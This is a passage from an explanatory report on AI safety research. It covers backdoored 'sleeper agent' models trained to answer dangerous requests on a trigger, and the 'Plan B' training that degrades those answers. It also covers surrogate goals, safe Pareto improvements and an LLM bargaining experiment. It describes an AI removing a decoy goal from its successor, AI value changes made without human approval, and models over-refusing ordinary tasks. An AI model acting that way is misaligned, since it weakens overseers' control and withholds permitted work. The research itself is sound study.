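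Stastny's first experiment built on research into "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when given a trigger phrase. That research had found that the hidden behaviour usually survives ordinary safety training. Stastny trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write "MEOW MEOW MEOW" in response to a trigger, then trained it without the trigger to answer all requests in lower case. In one version the model still wrote the meows when triggered, but about half the time in lower case, which it had never done before. In other versions the second stage destroyed the hidden behaviour, but had the drawback that the model now wrote everything in lower case.

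For the main experiment, he used the openly available models Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B. In the first stage, he trained each model to give useful answers to dangerous requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. In the second, he trained the models on pairs of answers, without the trigger. The pairs ranked refusal above any answer to a dangerous request, and a useless or misleading answer above a useful one. Including helpful answers to harmless requests kept the models from becoming useless in general. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

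Another language model then rated how useful the triggered answers would be to someone planning harm. After the first stage, the answers scored about 7.5 out of 10. Standard safety training, which taught only refusal, barely changed that score. Plan B greatly reduced the number of highly harmful answers, though a few remained and the effect varied between models. It also helped against some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and Stastny found no large drop in performance on two standard benchmarks.

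The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested another comparison to check whether Plan B merely disrupted the hidden behaviour by training on unusual text. In this version, a refusal in German replaced the useless answer. It weakened the hidden behaviour considerably at first, but Stastny attributed much of this effect to his use of a single stock refusal, which made a German one a very unlikely output for the model. With more natural refusals, Plan B did better than the German version, which mainly made triggered models refuse more often. Plan B mainly made their answers less useful.

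As a side effect, Plan B made the models refuse dangerous requests less often overall, because teaching a model to prefer a useless answer to a useful one also teaches it to answer. The extra answers were almost never useful. Stastny thought a company should test the method thoroughly before adopting it. He had not compared it with standard techniques for removing hidden behaviour.

Some listeners objected that this was simply alignment. If the method worked perfectly, the model would never give a harmful answer, so it might as well be Plan A. Stastny was sympathetic, but thought the method differed from alignment because the model still recognises the trigger and tries to misbehave, and the training changes only the form the misbehaviour takes. He said he would be more confident that it was alignment work if he could see how to extend it towards full alignment.

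The distinction could matter if someone later retrained the model. Stastny expected that repeated rounds of harmful training and Plan B would eventually make the harmful behaviour resistant, because the model would learn to care exactly how harmful its answers were. He said Plan B works on features of the behaviour that the model doesn't much care about. It may therefore be more likely to work on an AI that would cause suffering as a by-product than on one that wants others to suffer. Neither case has been tested. The researchers put the bad behaviour into the model themselves, and they measured how useful its answers were, not suffering.

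Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, have since found a similar effect by a different method. They built 5,000 "honeypots", answers that automated safety judges often flag as harmful but that would be of little practical use to anyone. They then modified existing jailbreak defences to include a mild preference for honeypots over truly harmful answers. On average across three models, attacks succeeded less often and produced less useful answers when they did succeed, while performance on normal tasks held up. Human reviewers of one model's answers found them less usable and often nonsensical. The results also show that counting successful attacks can be misleading, since a judge that flags nonsense as harmful can miss that a model's failures have become less harmful.

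OpenAI has also moved away from having its models choose only between refusing and complying. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), it trained its o3 model to refuse unsafe requests but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give "safe completions", which help as far as safety allows. A safe completion is meant to be useful to the person asking, which is not Plan B's aim.

Stastny had no follow-up planned, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) continued to study the dispositions of language models. In its *2025 Plans*, CLR proposed research on how models develop different personas, including their attitudes to risk and to acquiring resources. By the end of 2025, it had chosen to focus its experiments on undesirable personas. Its conceptual work focused on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs act for their owners that leave no owner worse off. This work was part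 of the research on bargaining and threats that Gloor had come to prefer.

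## How did surrogate goals enter the picture, and do they work?

Gloor came to favour surrogate goals, a defence against extortion. An AI's owner gives it an extra goal and loses nothing if a threatener targets that goal and carries out the threat.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea of surrogate goals to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work at the Center in 2016. Baumann coined the name and published the first account in December 2017, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Gloor's report doesn't contain the idea, although Oesterheld contributed other ideas to the report and Gloor commented on a draft of Baumann's post.

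A surrogate goal in an aligned AI is meant to limit the damage if a negotiation fails. Gloor's fail-safe measures also aim to limit damage, but in cases where people have lost control of the AI, so a surrogate goal in an aligned AI is not a fail-safe measure in his sense.

### How a surrogate goal deflects a threat

Baumann imagines someone who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so a blackmailer can demand money by threatening to kill her. She therefore makes herself care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from being made. A blackmailer who believes this can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life. She may still pay, but if she refuses, the worst result is that the blackmailer makes a useless sphere.

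People can't easily change what they care about, so Baumann intends surrogate goals for advanced AI, especially AI that controls money and has learned what its owner values.

An invented case shows what an AI agent's owner gains from a surrogate goal. Alice demands $50 from Bob's AI agent, which gives in 70% of the time. If it refuses, she spends $100 on something that does $300 of harm to Bob, such as advertisements attacking his business. Bob then gives his agent the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money.

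| Alice's threat | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Bob | 0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $300 = $125 | 0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $100 = $5 |
| Burn $100 | 0.7 × $50 + 0.3 × $0 = $35 | 0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $100 = $5 |

Bob saves $90 and Alice loses nothing. But the agent has to keep paying 70% of the time to stop something that doesn't hurt Bob.

### Baumann's conditions

The surrogate goal must not interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur, so the agent would rarely waste effort preventing them. Baumann prefers a goal that stays dormant until someone makes a threat, though the agent would then have the difficult task of telling threats from ordinary trade. The goal should also be separate from the original one, so that a single act can't violate both. It also helps if violations can vary in size, because a blackmailer who wants to raise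 the stakes can then threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

The surrogate goal must also be credible. If the blackmailer thinks it is a trick, he will threaten the original goal instead. Baumann later pointed out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this condition conflicts with non-interference. People usually infer what someone values from what they do, so an agent that never devotes resources to its surrogate goal gives them no evidence that it cares about it. AI developers might avoid the problem by letting others inspect an AI's goals.

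Finally, a threat against the surrogate goal should be about as attractive to the threatener as the original threat. In the invented case, if the surrogate threat cost Alice $120 to carry out, she would expect to lose $1 and would go back to threatening Bob. If it cost $80, her expected gain would rise from $5 to $11, which would encourage more extortion. Baumann also warns that threateners would have a reason to punish a change that makes them worse off, and that the punishment would target the original goal.

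If the harmless threat takes Alice exactly as many resources as the real one, she has no reason to prefer it. She needs a slight incentive, which the agent could provide by caring a little more about the surrogate goal or giving in a little less often to real threats.

The conditions become harder to meet when several people share a goal. If a whole family wants one member to live, a death threat pressures all of them, while a threat to make the sphere pressures only the person who adopted that goal. Baumann proposes that people with similar goals choose similarly related surrogate goals, but he doesn't know how they would coordinate on this.

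### What the threatener knows

A designer rarely knows exactly what each threat would cost the threatener. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who knows these costs and picks whichever threat is cheaper to carry out. The designer can make her more likely to threaten the surrogate goal by making that threat cheaper on average, but this also strengthens her bargaining position. Under a standard formula for dividing the gains from a deal, each dollar she saves on a fully credible threat lets her extract another 50 cents.

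In Baumann's example, the threatener's payoff from carrying out each threat varies around its average with a standard deviation of one unit. His formulas give these results for a fully credible threat:

| Average advantage of the surrogate threat | Chance that she chooses it | Expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 0.28 units |
| 1 unit | 76% | 0.60 units |
| 2 units | 92% | 1.03 units |
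| 3 units | 98% | 1.50 units |

If a unit is worth $10, an advantage of two units would secure about $83 of Bob's possible $90 saving and cost him about $10 in bargaining. The trade is worthwhile for Bob because the harm is large compared with the payment. This should be even more true of threats of astronomical suffering, which Baumann most wants to deflect.

The threatener may also be unsure how much the target really cares about the surrogate goal. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) shows that this can make the surrogate goal much less attractive to threaten if she has much to lose by threatening someone who turns out to be indifferent to it. In one of his examples, the logarithm of the target's vulnerability follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the threatener chooses the goal with the higher value of *μ* − *σ*²/2. If she knows exactly how vulnerable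 the original goal is, she chooses the surrogate goal only if its median vulnerability is more than 1.6 times the original's when *σ* is 1 for the surrogate goal, or more than 7 times when *σ* is 2. Baumann doesn't know whether real threateners would behave like this.

### Why owners might spoil the arrangement

Once Alice's threats are harmless to Bob, he would prefer an agent that always refuses them. But Alice breaks even only if the agent gives in at least two thirds of the time. If she suspects that Bob has made his agent tougher, she may return to real threats. If the agent refused all of those too, Bob would lose $300 each time she carried one out.

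Vojta Kovarik developed this kind of objection formally in 2021, in an article on surrogate goals that the Center on Long-Term Risk has listed. The change need not be deliberate. If conflict becomes less harmful, owners whose agents bargain harder will do better, and others will copy them. Surrogate goals would then work in an isolated encounter but gradually stop working as they became common.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, takes this problem seriously and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One remedy is to install the surrogate goal first and then let the agent decide how to bargain. The agent then loses something if a threat against that goal succeeds, so it has no reason to become reckless. If the owner instead sets the bargaining strategy later, knowing that the threats are harmless, the owner is still tempted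 to make it reckless.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought of adding a decoy to an AI's goals independently of Oesterheld. The decoy would protect against a reversed goal as well as extortion, making it a fail-safe measure in Gloor's sense. The AI's goal would be *U* = *V* + *W*, where *V* is again the description of human values and *W* treats the appearance of one particular long number on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If an error flipped the sign of *U*, the AI would merely fill the universe with papers bearing that number.

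But Yudkowsky thinks the AI would remove the decoy. It would realise that anyone who wrote the number would do so only because *W* penalises it, so the easiest way to prevent this would be to build a successor without *W*. In his terms, the goal is not reflectively consistent, because an agent that has it would want to change it. He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting *W* would not prevent it. *W* would also need a low enough weight that the AI spent little effort on preventing the event.

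Baumann accepts that the agent might remove the surrogate goal or protect it with another surrogate. He proposes making the agent also value keeping its goals as they are, but admits it isn't clear how to do this without blocking useful changes. He adds that some agents wouldn't need to change their goals at all. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses the best overall policy in advance and sticks to it, so it could treat threats against the sphere as serious because that policy works best.

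### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is often hard to tell whether a deal is one. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Whether the $5 is better depends on how they would have played.

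A *safe* Pareto improvement avoids this question. Formally, it is a rule *f* that replaces the players' strategies *p* with new strategies *f*(*p*). For every *p*, each player does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*, and for at least one *p*, some player does better. Surrogate goals are a special case if they meet Baumann's conditions.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). They consider players who send representatives to play for them and can't put probabilities on what the representatives will do. Their main result is that the players can sometimes still guarantee an improvement by changing the representatives' instructions. They assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that representatives play two games the same way if the games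 differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example based on Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, having agreed in advance what they will actually do in each case.

| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
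| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first player dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second player dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem and should choose as they would have before. If both write "dare", a lottery determines whether they both actually dare, with probability 5/12, or both swerve. In all other cases, they use an option that the second player would never choose voluntarily. It gives 8 to the first player and 0 to the second, and the first player then gives some of the 8 to the second.

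The example relies on binding agreements and payments between the players. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several versions of the idea on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made improvements much more frequent and larger, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt.

That disagreement could recreate the original conflict. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for players who do have beliefs about each other. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. In their example, two AI assistants must choose the same time for a meeting:

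| Time both choose | First owner's payoff | Second owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If they choose different times, both owners get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. A "renegotiation" program first works out what would happen by default. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise they keep the default. Here they could replace any clash with slot 3.

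The first main result is that each player will always prefer some renegotiation program to one that can't renegotiate, if they expect no punishment for being willing to renegotiate and choose renegotiation when their expected payoff is the same either way. The second, under similar assumptions, is that players will be willing to renegotiate far enough that each gets at least the lowest payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, this guarantees each owner 1 instead of 0, but doesn't guarantee that they reach slot 1 or slot 2, where one of them would get 3.

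These results require programs that can read each other exactly and players who commit independently. In a later agenda, DiGiovanni treats both assumptions, and the one about punishment, as open problems, and concedes that the program behind the second result needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The theory shows that well-informed agents could have good reasons to limit the harm from conflict, but it doesn't yet cover agents that move at different times or can't fully inspect each other.

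### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues carried out what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. Each scenario contained an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

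They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the new version in a fresh conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

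The main measure compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it had given in to the ordinary threat before. The researchers drew 20 answers per scenario and averaged the squared differences between the two rates. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was just behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged.

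To check for side effects, the researchers used another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from being burned but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the models could reason first and by more than 10% when they couldn't. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The researchers favour the three-step procedure overall because it leaves a model's behaviour alone unless it detects a surrogate threat.

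The models date from 2023 and 2024, and their limitations may explain some of the difficulties. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats until the researchers told them not to.

The experiment tested only the target's side of the mechanism. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, and the models could only give in or refuse. A real agent might respond to threatened attack advertisements by running its own campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with a surrogate goal, which would test more directly whether the surrogate goal works.

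### What the Center on Long-Term Risk works on now

The Center on Long-Term Risk included surrogate goals in its 2020 research agenda, Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, conflict, and transformative artificial intelligence*. In 2025, alongside its experiments with language models, it began drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make safe Pareto improvements more likely.

DiGiovanni's agenda, which the centre published in April 2026, focuses on the risk that people or early AIs will accidentally rule out such improvements. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. The exception would require great confidence that the AI couldn't misuse it to make other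 changes.

The agenda has three parts: testing current models for behaviour that rules out safe Pareto improvements, studying when agents would choose to adopt them, and preparing to hand some of the research over to AI. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these improvements by default, but thinks the stakes justify making this more likely.

Few people are available to do the work. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk describes progress on all three parts but says that "very limited capacity" is holding the work back. Of the centre's eight summer fellows, one is working on safe Pareto improvements and six are studying the personas of language models. The centre has decided to focus its persona research on malevolent personas.
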